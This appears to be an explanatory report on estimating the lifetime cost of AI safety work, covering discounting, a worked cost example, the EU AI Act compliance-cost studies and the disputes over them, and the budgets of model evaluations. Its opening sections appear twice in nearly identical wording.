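# Estimating the lifetime cost of AI safety work

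## What a lifetime cost estimate of AI safety work includes

AI safety work is the testing, monitoring, correcting and auditing that people do to keep AI systems from causing harm. Before anyone uses a system, its developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack or whether it takes actions that nobody authorised. While the system runs, automated monitors, which are often AI models themselves, check its inputs, outputs or reasoning, and people review the cases that the monitors send them. Outside auditors examine the system, and people clean up after incidents. When the system is retired, someone has to switch it off and deal with its records, its access rights and the customers who relied on it.

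A lifetime cost estimate, also called a lifecycle cost, adds up all the costs from first design to retirement. Governments have long asked for such estimates when they buy ships or computer systems, and the same arithmetic works for AI safety with little change. The hard parts are finding the inputs and deciding what to count.

### Whose cost

The same safety measure can cost a developer and a deployer different amounts. A developer, the company that trains the model, must pay to release a system and keep it on the market. A deployer, such as an insurer that uses the model to process claims, starts with a finished product and pays for the approvals, reviews and record-keeping around it. These costs are rarely in one budget. ITPro's *The hidden cost of AI is now governance* describes the work as spread across IT, security, legal, risk and data teams. A deployer that searches its accounts for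 "AI safety" may therefore find almost nothing and wrongly conclude that it spends almost nothing.

An outside evaluator, a firm or institute that tests other people's systems, is concerned more narrowly with whether its fees and grants cover its staff and computing. A state weighing a new rule wants the cost to society as a whole. If a regulator fines a developer $2 million, the government gains what the developer loses, so society loses nothing directly. For this reason, the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending and regulation, treats fines as transfers. The manual also limits appraisal, with few exceptions, to effects on UK residents. A British appraisal would therefore usually exclude harm that an AI agent does to a customer in Brazil, although a developer that has to compensate the customer would count it. The state also should not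 add an auditor's payroll to the fee that the deployer pays for the audit, since the fee already covers the payroll.

### Four kinds of cost and a formula

Evaluating a model before its release is a one-off cost. Recurring costs, such as an annual outside audit, come every year regardless of traffic. Per-use costs, such as the computing a monitor uses or the minutes a reviewer spends, arise with each case the system handles. The cost of human review depends most on the flag rate, the share of cases that the monitor sends to a person.

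Contingent costs arise only if some event happens, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. The UK government distinguishes the impact cost (here, the business lost while the files are missing) from the correction cost (restoring them) and the prevention cost (what the operator spent beforehand to make the accident less likely). Most AI safety work is prevention cost in this scheme. An estimate of what an incident costs should include both impact and correction, but the impact cost is easy to overlook because it isn't invoiced.

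Put together, for a system that runs for T years:

Lifetime cost = one-off costs + the sum over years t = 1 to T of [recurring costs + volume × per-use cost + probability × cost of incidents] ÷ (1 + r)^t + retirement ÷ (1 + r)^T

Volume is the number of cases in a year. The probability term is the expected number of incidents in a year, so a one-in-ten yearly chance of a $1 million incident adds $100,000 to the estimate for each year. Retirement is also a one-off cost, but it is a separate term in the formula because it comes at the end.

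The letter r is the discount rate, which gives money due later a smaller weight than money due now. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, also divide by (1 + r)^t to convert a future year's expected net benefits into a present value. British appraisal uses a real rate, so the estimator has to remove general inflation from the costs before applying it. Some prices move differently from the rest and need their own forecasts. The UK government gives the example of computers, which have become cheaper relative to other things. In an AI safety budget, the monitor's computing may well get cheaper while the reviewers' wages rise.

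The February 2026 edition of the British manual sets r at 3.5% for the first 30 years. In November 2026 the government lowered the headline rate to 3%, as the University of York (2026) reported, after a review by Freeman and Groom for the Treasury. The two economists also recommended a rate of 1.5% for what they call social insurance projects, which are public measures against severe risks to society as a whole, such as pandemic preparedness. They reason that these measures bring the largest benefits when society is poorest, which is when benefits are worth most. A state programme against catastrophic AI failures might fit that description, but routine review of an insurer's claims agent would not.

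### A worked example

Imagine an AI agent that handles 1 million cases a year for five years. Every input in the table is invented.

| Item | Kind of cost | How the sum arises | Per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | One-off | Single payment | – | $400,000 |
| Re-evaluation | Recurring | 3 model updates × $60,000 | $180,000 | $900,000 |
| Automated monitor | Per-use | 1 million cases × $0.01 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
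| Human review | Per-use | 2% of cases × 6 minutes × $60 an hour | $120,000 | $600,000 |
| Outside audit | Recurring | Annual fee | $150,000 | $750,000 |
| Incidents | Contingent | 0.1 a year × $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Retirement | One-off | Single payment at the end | – | $100,000 |
| Total | | | $560,000 | $3,300,000 |

Human review costs twelve times as much as the monitor, even though the monitor checks every case and reviewers check only 2% of them. Out of a million cases, reviewers check 20,000. At six minutes each, this takes 2,000 hours, a little more than one full-time employee works in a year, and at $60 an hour it costs $120,000.

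Without discounting, the lifetime cost is $3.3 million. If the first evaluation falls at the start, the yearly costs at the end of each year and retirement at the end of the fifth, the discounted total is about $3.01 million at a rate of 3.5%, $3.05 million at the new British rate of 3%, and $3.17 million at 1.5%. The choice among official rates makes little difference over five years. A company with a high cost of capital that discounted at 10% would get about $2.58 million. That changes the total more, but still less than deciding what to count does.

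Evaluation before release makes up 12% of the undiscounted total, but that share depends on the chosen inputs and is not a finding about AI safety. If traffic rose from 1 million to 10 million cases a year and the number of incidents stayed the same, the share would fall to about 4%. If traffic stayed at 1 million cases but the first evaluation cost $4 million, as it might for a more dangerous model, the share would be 58%. Anyone who claims that most of the cost of safety comes before or after release should therefore be ready to justify their assumptions about volume, flag rates and the price of evaluations.

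### From the base estimate to a forecast

The $3.3 million is a base estimate, the forecast before any correction for bias or risk. It is also a gross figure, so it includes business as usual, which is whatever the organisation would have spent anyway. The estimator subtracts that spending to find what a safety measure adds. For example, if the deployer would have checked 1% of the agent's cases for quality regardless of safety, that checking would cost $60,000 a year on the same assumptions, or $300,000 over five years. The added cost of safety would then be $3.0 million.

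Is a quality check safety work, though? *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) would suggest that it often isn't.

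## What a lifetime cost estimate of AI safety work includes

AI safety work is the testing, monitoring, correcting and auditing meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. Before anyone uses a system, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack or takes unauthorised actions. For as long as the system runs, automated monitors, often AI models themselves, check its inputs, outputs or reasoning, and people review the cases the monitors send them. The work also includes outside audits and cleaning up after incidents. At the end, somebody has to switch the system off and deal with its records, its access rights and the customers who relied on it.

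A lifetime cost estimate, also called a lifecycle cost, adds up every cost of the work from first design to retirement. Governments have long asked for such estimates when they buy ships or computer systems, and the same arithmetic works for AI safety with little change. The hard parts are finding the inputs and deciding what to count.

### Whose cost

The cost of a safety measure depends on whose spending is counted. For a developer, the company that trains the model, it is what the company must spend to release a system and keep it on the market. A deployer, such as an insurer that uses the model to process claims, starts with a finished product and pays for the approvals, reviews and record-keeping around it. The deployer's costs rarely sit in one budget. ITPro's *The hidden cost of AI is now governance* describes the work as spread across IT, security, legal, risk and data teams, so a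 deployer that looks for an "AI safety" line in its accounts may find almost nothing and wrongly conclude that it spends almost nothing.

An outside evaluator, a firm or institute that tests other people's systems, is concerned more narrowly with whether its fees and grants cover its staff and computing. A state that is weighing a new rule wants the cost to society as a whole. If a regulator fines a developer $2 million, the money moves from the developer to the government, and society loses nothing directly. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending and regulation, treats fines as transfers for this reason. The manual also limits appraisal, with few exceptions, to effects on UK residents. A British appraisal would therefore usually exclude harm that an AI agent does to a customer in Brazil, although a developer that has to compensate the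 customer will count it. The state also should not add an auditor's payroll to the fee that the deployer pays for the audit, since the fee already covers the payroll.

### Four kinds of cost and a formula

One-off costs include evaluating a model before its release. Recurring costs, such as an annual outside audit, come every year regardless of traffic. Per-use costs, such as a monitor's computing and a reviewer's time, grow with the number of cases the system handles. The cost of human review depends most on the flag rate, the share of cases that the monitor sends to a person.

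Contingent costs arise only if some event happens. The UK government distinguishes impact, correction and prevention costs. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the impact cost is the business lost while the files are missing, the correction cost is the cost of restoring them, and the prevention cost is what the operator spent beforehand to make the accident less likely. Most AI safety work is a prevention cost under this scheme. An estimate of an incident's cost should include both impact and correction, though the impact is easier to overlook because it doesn't come with an invoice.

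Put together, for a system that runs for T years:

Lifetime cost = one-off costs + the sum over years t = 1 to T of [recurring costs + volume × per-use cost + probability × cost of incidents] ÷ (1 + r)^t + retirement ÷ (1 + r)^T

Volume is the number of cases in a year. The probability term is the expected number of incidents in a year, so a one-in-ten yearly chance of a $1 million incident counts as $100,000 a year. Retirement is also a one-off cost, but the formula lists it separately because it falls at the end.

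The discount rate, r, gives money due later less weight than money due now. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) uses the same division by (1 + r)^t to turn the expected net benefits of a future year into a present value. British appraisal uses a real rate, so the estimator has to remove general inflation from the costs before applying it. Prices that don't follow general inflation need their own forecasts. The UK government gives the example of computers, which have become cheaper relative to other things. In an AI safety budget, the monitor's computing may well get cheaper while the reviewers' wages rise.

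The February 2026 edition of the British manual sets r at 3.5% for the first 30 years. In November 2026 the government lowered the headline rate to 3% after a review by Freeman and Groom for the Treasury (University of York, 2026). They also recommended a rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, which are public measures against severe risks to society as a whole, such as pandemic preparedness. They argue that these measures bring the largest benefits when society is poorest, which is when benefits are worth most. A state programme against catastrophic AI failures might count as social insurance, but routine review of an insurer's claims agent would not.

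### A worked example

Imagine an AI agent that handles 1 million cases a year for five years. Every input in the table is invented.

| Item | Kind of cost | How the sum arises | Per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | One-off | Single payment | – | $400,000 |
| Re-evaluation | Recurring | 3 model updates × $60,000 | $180,000 | $900,000 |
| Automated monitor | Per-use | 1 million cases × $0.01 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
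| Human review | Per-use | 2% of cases × 6 minutes × $60 an hour | $120,000 | $600,000 |
| Outside audit | Recurring | Annual fee | $150,000 | $750,000 |
| Incidents | Contingent | 0.1 a year × $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Retirement | One-off | Single payment at the end | – | $100,000 |
| Total | | | $560,000 | $3,300,000 |

Human reviewers check two percent of a million cases, or 20,000. At six minutes each, these take 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. At $60 an hour, the review costs $120,000, twelve times as much as the monitor, even though the monitor checks every case.

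Without discounting, the lifetime cost is $3.3 million. To discount it, assume that the first evaluation is paid for at the start, the yearly costs at the end of each year, and retirement at the end of the fifth year. The total is then about $3.01 million at a rate of 3.5%, $3.05 million at the new British rate of 3%, and $3.17 million at 1.5%. Over five years, the choice among official rates makes little difference to the total. A company with expensive capital that discounted at 10% would get about $2.58 million.

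Evaluation before release makes up 12% of the undiscounted total. This share depends on the chosen inputs, so it is not a general finding about AI safety. If traffic rises from 1 million to 10 million cases a year and the number of incidents stays the same, the share drops to about 4%. If traffic stays at 1 million cases but the first evaluation costs $4 million, as it might for a more dangerous model, the share rises to 58%. Any claim that most of the cost of safety comes before or after release therefore depends on assumptions about volume, flag rates and the price of evaluations, which need to be justified.

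### From the base estimate to a forecast

The $3.3 million is a base estimate, the forecast before any correction for bias or risk. It is also a gross figure, so the estimator subtracts business as usual, which is what the organisation would have spent anyway, to find what a safety measure adds. If the deployer would have checked 1% of the agent's cases for quality regardless of safety, that checking would cost $60,000 a year on the same assumptions, or $300,000 over five years, and the added cost of safety would fall to $3.0 million.

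Whether a quality check counts as safety work depends partly on its purpose. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 seminar on human oversight at Dagstuhl in Germany, defines such oversight as deliberate and effective in making harms rarer and less severe. A clerk who samples cases for spelling and tone, and occasionally finds a dangerous one by chance, does not meet that definition. If the same clerk is told to look for dangerous cases and stop them, the cost moves from business as usual to safety, even though the payroll stays the same.

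Estimates of business-as-usual spending can be gamed. A company that opposes a rule gains from a low figure, which makes more of its safety budget look like a cost of the rule, while a regulator gains from a high one. The UK government asks appraisers to give the costs of each option in absolute terms and to show business as usual beside them instead of setting it to zero, so that readers can do the subtraction themselves and dispute the result.

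Optimism bias is the tendency of planners to underestimate costs. A team might budget for three model updates a year because the developer shipped three last year, and then get six. In the example, that mistake alone adds $180,000 a year and raises the total from $3.3 million to $4.2 million. Estimators usually correct for the bias by adding an uplift, a percentage of the base estimate derived from past overruns.

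Even an unbiased forecast reduces many possible costs to one number. The P50 is the cost that has a 50% chance of not being exceeded, and the P80 is the cost with an 80% chance. Suppose that incidents are the only uncertain item in the example and that no year brings more than one. The chance of five years without an incident is then 59%, and the total cost in that case is $2.8 million. With one incident, which has a 33% chance, the total is $3.8 million. So the P50 is $2.8 million and the P80 is $3.8 million. The base estimate of $3.3 million is an average that matches none of the possible totals, and a finance director who reserves that amount has a 59% chance of reserving too much and a 41% chance of reserving too little.

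Percentiles have a weakness too. The UK government warns that they often fail to capture tail risks, which are rare events with extreme costs. If the agent also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion of damage over its life, the P80 would not change, but the average would rise by $1 million.

### Where to draw the boundary

Security work is the most common source of disagreement about what to count. Limits on what an agent may access protect customers from the agent, but they also protect the company from thieves. If a full-time security engineer costs $200,000 a year and spends half their time on such limits, counting that time adds $500,000 to the example over five years. A company that would have employed the engineer anyway could just as reasonably add nothing.

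Safety controls also block some harmless work. If each completed case is worth $2 to the deployer and the controls wrongly block 1% of cases, the deployer loses $20,000 a year, or $100,000 in all, though this loss appears on no invoice. Delay also has a cost. At $2 a case the agent earns $2 million a year, so waiting two months for evaluation results costs about $333,000 if the agent's retirement date is fixed. If the agent instead runs for five full years from whenever it starts, the benefits are only postponed, and the loss is nearer $50,000 at a 3.5% discount rate. Including security, lost usefulness and the higher delay cost raises the estimate from $3.3 million to about $4.2 million.

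Leaving incidents out of the estimate can mislead someone choosing between options. One could argue for excluding them because they are a cost of failed safety rather than of safety work, and doing so would reduce the example to $2.8 million. But halving human review, for instance, would save $300,000 over five years. If it also doubled the expected number of incidents, the operator would lose another $500,000, and an estimate without incidents would include only the saving.

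A published cost estimate can fall well short of the full cost of keeping AI agents safe. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) puts the yearly cost of running governed AI agents across 500 components of an organisation's information systems at €450,222. Computing for the models accounts for only 7% of this, and two FTEs of human governance for 60%. These figures are calculated from assumptions, not observed spending. The total excludes everything that an adopter must build first, including the evaluation bench, the policy catalogue and staff training, because those costs vary too much between organisations for a generic figure. It also excludes human supervision of the agents, which the model deducts from the savings instead.

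*The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025), a framework for calculating the return on AI investments, counts a much wider range of costs. Its operating costs include monitoring tools, security testing, audit paperwork and higher insurance premiums, and it adds a reserve of 10 to 15% of the AI operating budget for problems that nobody modelled. But many of the listed costs, such as retraining and data pipelines, are ordinary expenses of having an AI system, so copying the whole list into a safety budget would overstate the cost of safety.

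The estimate also depends on the date it starts from. Once the company has paid $400,000 for the evaluation before release, that money is a sunk cost and is irrelevant to whether to keep the agent running. The estimate for that decision is $2.9 million. Starting safety work late can also raise its cost. David Menninger, an analyst at the research firm ISG, told ITPro that in many enterprises the biggest cost has been fitting governance to AI systems after the fact, which can add months to a rollout. His claim is plausible, but the cost figures he offers cover whole AI projects, so they do not show how much of the extra spending is for governance.

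### An official procedure

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a guide to lifetime cost estimates in 2009 and updated it in its *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020). The guide's chapter *Cost Estimating Best Practices and the Estimating Process* sets out 12 steps and 18 best practices, none of which depends on the type of programme.

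The estimator first defines the purpose of the estimate. *Twelve Steps of a High-Quality Cost Estimating Process*, a summary from an earlier edition, also includes identifying who will receive the estimate in this step. After making a plan, the estimator writes a technical description of the programme. For an AI agent, this would cover which model it uses, what it may do, how many cases it handles and how often the developer updates it. The estimator then breaks the work into elements, in enough detail that nothing is omitted or counted twice, and lists the ground rules and assumptions, which should include the estimate's boundary. After that, the estimator collects data and prices each element.

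GAO wants a group outside the organisation to produce a second estimate. Its *Types of Cost Estimates* describes this independent estimate as an unbiased test of whether the programme office's figure is reasonable. For AI safety work, the outside group would need the operator's usage and incident records, or it would only be repeating the operator's assumptions.

The estimator next tests how sensitive the total is to each assumption by changing one at a time. In the worked example, doubling the monitor's price adds $50,000 over five years, while doubling the share of cases under human review adds $600,000, so time is better spent finding the true flag rate than negotiating the monitor's price. The estimator then uses a risk analysis to assign a confidence level to the total, documents the work in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to reproduce, and submits it to management for approval.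 After that, the estimator keeps the estimate current by replacing forecasts with actual costs and explaining the differences.

GAO also recommends, as a best practice, basing an estimate on the historical record of comparable programmes, as a navy can do with decades of past ships. A company estimating the cost of overseeing its first AI agent has no completed lifecycle of its own to use, so it has to take its inputs from regulators' calculations, other organisations' budgets, laboratory measurements and staffing records.

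## Task-by-task estimates: the European Union's figures for high-risk AI

Regulators usually estimate the cost of a new rule by listing the tasks it creates and how long each one takes. The European Commission ordered such an estimate while drafting the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which could endanger people's safety or fundamental rights, such as software that assesses students or decides who gets into a school. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimates that meeting those duties costs about 17% of what an AI system costs to develop. The researchers, from the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, published the minutes per task and hourly rates they used, so anyone can check the calculation.

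### From minutes to billions

Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model, a Dutch method for measuring the paperwork that rules create. They chose the German government's version because it includes standard times, by level of complexity, for common activities such as filling in forms or holding meetings. They took the duties from a 2020 Commission white paper, split each duty into activities, assigned each activity a number of minutes, and priced the time at €32 an hour, Eurostat's average for the information and communication sector. Then they added purchases and extra staff. The resulting estimate is for a normally efficient company making one "AI unit", an imaginary product that costs €170,000 to develop.

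| Requirement | Staff time | Cost of that time | Purchases and extra staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 hours | €2,763 | – | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 hours | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 hours | €3,627 | – | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 hours | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 hours | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
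| All five | 343 hours | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

Dividing €29,277 by €170,000 gives 17.2%. The €170,000 comes from price guides on commercial websites, which put a customised AI system at $100,000 to $300,000. The team took the middle of that range and argued that the exact value hardly matters, because the experts who reviewed the estimates judged them against the same imaginary product. But eight hours of staff training costs the same whether the system costs €50,000 or €500,000, so a percentage calculated for one product may be badly wrong for a cheaper or more expensive one.

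To scale the estimate from one product to the whole EU, the team divided forecasts of European AI spending by €170,000 to get the number of units, then multiplied that number by €29,277. The two market forecasts differ by a factor of two for 2025, so the total for that year ranged from €5.5 billion to €11.4 billion.

They then deducted the cost of required work that companies would do anyway. They estimated how much of it companies already did by ranking sectors by how intensively each one uses data, rather than by measuring it directly. They assumed that the top sector, IT, already did half of the work and that the others would partly or wholly catch up by 2025. This cut the cost for 2025 by 36%, to €18,629 per unit, or 11% of the unit's value. They also assumed that only 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk, which left a cost of between €347 million and €726 million for 2025.

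### What the bill leaves out

Several inputs look low. Most experts at a workshop said €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. The team kept the rate, reasoning that the experts worked in countries richer than the EU average.

For robustness, the team listed penetration tests at €5,000 to €10,000 and an outside "red team", people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, at €200 an hour for about 30 hours. The red team alone would cost €6,000, but the total includes only €5,000 for all security testing. Under the first requirement, the team listed buying extra data to make a training set broad enough, but gave no price.

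The team allowed 1,800 minutes, or €960, for answering customers' questions under the heading "per month", but counted that amount only once. The heading may be a mistake. If it is right, a year of questions costs €11,520, and the total rises to almost €40,000, or 23% of the unit's value.

The estimates do not include legal advice, although many companies told the team they would need it for every requirement. Lawyers' rates ranged from €250 to €1,600 an hour, so even 20 hours of the cheapest advice would add €5,000.

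The team estimated that an outside body would charge €18,200 to certify one AI unit and that the company would spend 150 hours preparing the documents, a figure they borrowed from the time it takes to document a laptop. Together these add €23,000, which brings the total cost of compliance and certification to 31% of the unit's value. But experts from the medical-device industry, which already sells some AI software under similar rules, said that certifiers rarely if ever examine software this way, because they lack the expertise, exhaustive testing is nearly impossible, and they fear legal trouble if they miss a defect. Companies would instead have to set up an audited quality management system, which costs far more.

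Most of these gaps make the estimate too low. Leaving out learning makes it too high, because a company's second product should take less time than its first. Only the records of past regulations can show whether forecasts of this kind usually turn out too high.

### Four hours a week of human oversight

Renda and colleagues wrote that human oversight is "not easily applied to standardised tables", understandably, since the white paper had used the term for four different arrangements. A person might have to approve a decision before it takes effect, as with the refusal of a social security benefit. A person might review the decision afterwards, as with a refused credit card application. Someone might watch the system while it runs and be able to stop it. Or the designers might build in limits, such as when a driverless car stops because its sensors have become unreliable.

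The team did not know what oversight would count as meaningful for each system, how many existing systems had too little of it, or whether complying would mean redesigning the systems themselves.

The team assumed that a company would assign a tenth of an experienced data scientist's time, which costs €6,400 a year, and buy €500 of software. The company would also spend 27 hours, worth €864, on hiring, software upgrades and training. The team called for "extensive" staff training and allotted eight of the 27 hours to it.

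At €32 an hour, €6,400 buys 200 hours a year, a little under four hours a week. That may be enough for a system that makes a few decisions a day. It would be far too little for the invented claims agent in the worked example above, which sends 20,000 cases a year to human reviewers. At six minutes each, 200 hours would cover 2,000 of them. The estimate doesn't account for volume, so a benefits office that must approve every refusal gets the same 200 hours whether it refuses 500 people or 50,000.

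The package also leaves unclear who does the overseeing, because the team did not distinguish between developers and deployers. They expected the costs to spread down the supply chain anyway. In one of their illustrations, a developer sells the same system to three deployers for €50,000 each. By their method that is slightly less than one AI unit, so the three deployers would share about 176 hours of oversight a year. Each would have a little over an hour a week, although each would need somebody who understands the system and is there when it goes wrong.

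The team also budgeted one full-time employee, at €62,400 a year, to maintain a company's quality management system. Such a system can serve many products, so comparing this figure with the oversight estimate is a bit unfair. Still, it is strange to budget ten times as much staff time for keeping procedures up to date as for watching the AI. The staffing of systems already in operation is better evidence of how much work oversight takes.

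### One year or five

The team called €29,277 an annual cost, but also described it as what an average company would need over the lifecycle of an average AI application. Both descriptions can be right only if the application lasts a year.

If the company pays for the software and the 27 hours only once, and only the data scientist's salary recurs, human oversight would cost €7,764 in the first year and €6,400 in each of the next four, or €33,364 over five years. That is about 20% of the unit's value, compared with 4.6% for the first year alone.

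Across all five requirements, extra staff cost €12,800 a year. If only the staff cost recurs, five years of compliance cost €80,477, or 47% of the unit's value. If every cost recurs, as the word "annual" implies, the total is about €146,000, or 86%. The true cost is probably nearer the lower figure, since staff don't have to learn the same rules every year, but tests and training do need repeating when a model changes.

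The EU-wide projection has the same flaw on a larger scale. It counts only the units that companies would develop in each year, so a system from 2023 drops out of the 2024 figure even though its overseers still need to be paid. If every unit from 2022 to 2024 were still running in 2025 and still incurred its €12,800 staff cost, the highest projection for 2025, before any deduction, would rise from €11.4 billion to about €19 billion.

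### Where the €31 billion came from

The public argument was about the Act's overall cost. Mueller (2021) estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. In a press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he added that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

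CEPS, the think tank behind the original study, responded in September 2021 with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. It guessed that Mueller had multiplied the 17% by the highest forecast of all AI investment in Europe. This fits the original study's high projections for 2021 to 2025, which total €31.3 billion before any deduction. With both deductions, they total €2.4 billion.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the share of systems that count as high-risk. Applying the duties to only 10% of systems cuts the estimate from €31.3 billion to €3.1 billion, and subtracting what companies would spend anyway removes only another €0.7 billion. Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10% was arbitrary and that up to 35% of the European economy was in the sectors the Act covers. CEPS pointed out that the Act singles out particular applications, not whole sectors, such as education software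 that assesses students or decides who is admitted.

CEPS was right about that, and the study does not support the €31 billion figure. But the 10% high-risk share was also an assumption. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%, and CEPS conceded that researchers could challenge the figure. After business-as-usual costs are deducted, the five-year total is €1.2 billion at 5%, €3.6 billion at 15% and €8.5 billion at Mueller's 35%. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller himself said that the debate depended on this share. Later that year, Barczentewicz and Mueller argued in *More Than Meets The AI* (2021) that the Act defined AI so broadly that it would regulate a wide range of software. If so, the number of systems would also grow, whatever share of them is high-risk.

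Another dispute was over business as usual, the work companies would do without the law. A Commission spokesperson told Tech Monitor that companies already have to make their products robust and accurate to sell them. Mueller replied that, in that case, nobody needs the law. This doesn't follow, because some companies may already do nearly all of the required work while others do almost none, and a law can be worth having because of the others. His objection would be stronger against anyone who subtracts the cost of business as usual but still credits the law with all the benefits.

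The €400,000 came from the estimate for a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing and checking products. Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at Philips, told the team what such a system would cost a medical-device company with 100 employees that had none. He estimated €193,000 to €330,050 to set it up, including the examination of one product, and €71,400 a year to maintain it. CEPS suspected Mueller of adding the highest set-up cost to the annual maintenance cost. Renda and colleagues had done the same, and gave €401,450 as the most that such a company would pay in its first year. Mueller's error was applying this sum to businesses with up to 50 employees, when the study gives a range of €216,000 to €319,000 for a business with 50.

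The Commission's side made the opposite mistake. An official told Tech Monitor that most of these companies already had quality systems and so would face no additional costs. Commission staff had also left the item out of their own impact assessment because, they told ITIF, including it would be "misleading". Yet Renda and colleagues had estimated that a company with an existing system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and bring one product to market, mostly for audits and a separate information security system.

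Neither side worked out a lifetime cost. Over five years, a company with 100 employees that starts without a quality system would pay €550,000 to €687,000, well above the €400,000 that the Commission called exceptional.

The team observed that the overall cost of compliance would also fall if companies avoided regulated products altogether, as some said they might. But the people who would have used those products would lose something, and neither the study's totals nor Mueller's €31 billion includes that loss. In *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson looked at both the Commission's analysis and Mueller's criticism of it, and chose to study costs at the level of the enterprise and leave the macroeconomics for later. That seems sensible, given how much of the EU-wide total depends on one guessed percentage.

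### The cost of missing standards

Complying is easier when companies can follow harmonised standards, technical documents that explain how to meet a law's requirements. The standards for the AI Act were late, so in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until standards or other guidance were ready, or until a fixed final date at the latest. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that complying without standards would cost 34% more, or an extra €68 million to €204 million a year.

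The range is 34% of an older estimate, which put compliance at €100 million to €500 million a year and verification at about another €100 million. The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme to prepare for the Act. Of the respondents, 20% expected their costs to rise by more than 80%, 13.33% expected a rise of 50 to 80%, and 26.67% expected a rise of 20 to 50%. The remaining 40% could not give a figure.

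The staff did not show how they got from these answers to an average, but it is easy to rebuild. Take 80 for the top group and the midpoints, 65 and 35, for the other two:

0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 = 34

The weights add up to only 60%, so the calculation treats companies that gave no figure as if they expected no increase. The average among companies that gave a figure is about 57%, which would raise the extra cost to between €113 million and €340 million a year. Even this may be too low, because it counts the top group at 80%, the minimum for that group.

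The 57% also deserves little weight. The survey had 44 respondents, but the percentages for this question only correspond to whole numbers of companies if 15 or 30 answered it. That means either nine or 18 companies gave a figure, and the Commission's estimate for the entire EU is based on their answers. Nearly half of the survey's respondents had more than 750 employees. Companies that wanted a postponement also had a reason to expect the worst, or to say they did.

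Other savings in the document have equally weak support. The largest is €222.75 million a year from dropping a duty on companies to ensure their employees understand AI. The staff multiplied 222,750 companies by €1,000 each, a figure based on their own judgement. In the survey, 36% of respondents had put their yearly cost between €0 and €10,000.

The staff also still used the 2021 estimates. To value lighter paperwork for mid-sized companies, they took a quarter of about €8,000, which matches the sum of the records and information items in the 2021 table. They again assumed that 5 to 15% of AI developers would be subject to the high-risk duties, four years after Mueller had called the 10% figure arbitrary.

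The price of labour was the only input that had visibly changed. The staff used €40 an hour for the time it takes to register a system, after finding that labour in the same sector cost an average of €37.19 an hour in 2020. At €40, the cost for one AI unit rises from €29,277 to €35,221, or 20.7% of the unit's value.

The staff wrote that they had no reliable evidence of compliance costs from which to calculate savings for the Commission's other proposals. One of these would give companies more freedom in how they monitor high-risk systems after putting them on the market. This monitoring continues as long as the system does, so the staff had no figure for one of the main recurring costs in any lifetime estimate.

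The 2021 figures are even less help with general-purpose models, which are large, can be adapted by companies to many tasks, and have separate rules under the Act. The study's method would count a model that cost €170 million to develop as 1,000 AI units and put its compliance cost at €29 million, including the equivalent of 100 full-time data scientists for human oversight. Nobody chose the inputs with such a model in mind, so there is little reason to believe the result.

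In 2025 the European Commission estimated the cost of supervising systems built on these models, but only the cost to regulators. Its staff estimated that national authorities would need at least 117 full-time employees, compared with 55 if the EU's AI Office did the work, a difference of €3.7 million a year. The figure of 117 assumes ten employees in each of ten countries and one in each of the other 17.

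## Budgets and prices of evaluations and outside audits

Several organisations already test general-purpose models professionally, and some of their prices and budgets are public. One run of a simple benchmark can cost eight cents, while a close, continuous audit of a developer might cost several million dollars a year. A forecaster has to decide which price applies and how often someone will pay it.

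### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation team has to write tasks, find out how well people do on them, run the model and have experts interpret the results. When the developer releases a new version, the team runs and interprets the tests again. The $400,000 evaluation in the worked example above could break down as follows, again with invented inputs:

| Part | How the sum arises | First evaluation | Each repeat |
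|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | 100 tasks × 22 hours × $100 an hour | $220,000 | – |
| Human baseline | 100 tasks × 3 people × 4 hours × $100 an hour | $120,000 | – |
| Computing | 100 tasks × 8 attempts × $25 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expert analysis | 400 hours × $100 an hour | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | | $400,000 | $60,000 |

The human baseline is the score that paid people get on the same tasks. Without it, a score of 60% could mean that the model matches experts or falls far short of them. The tasks and the baseline make up 85% of the first bill, and the team can reuse both, so each repeat costs $60,000.

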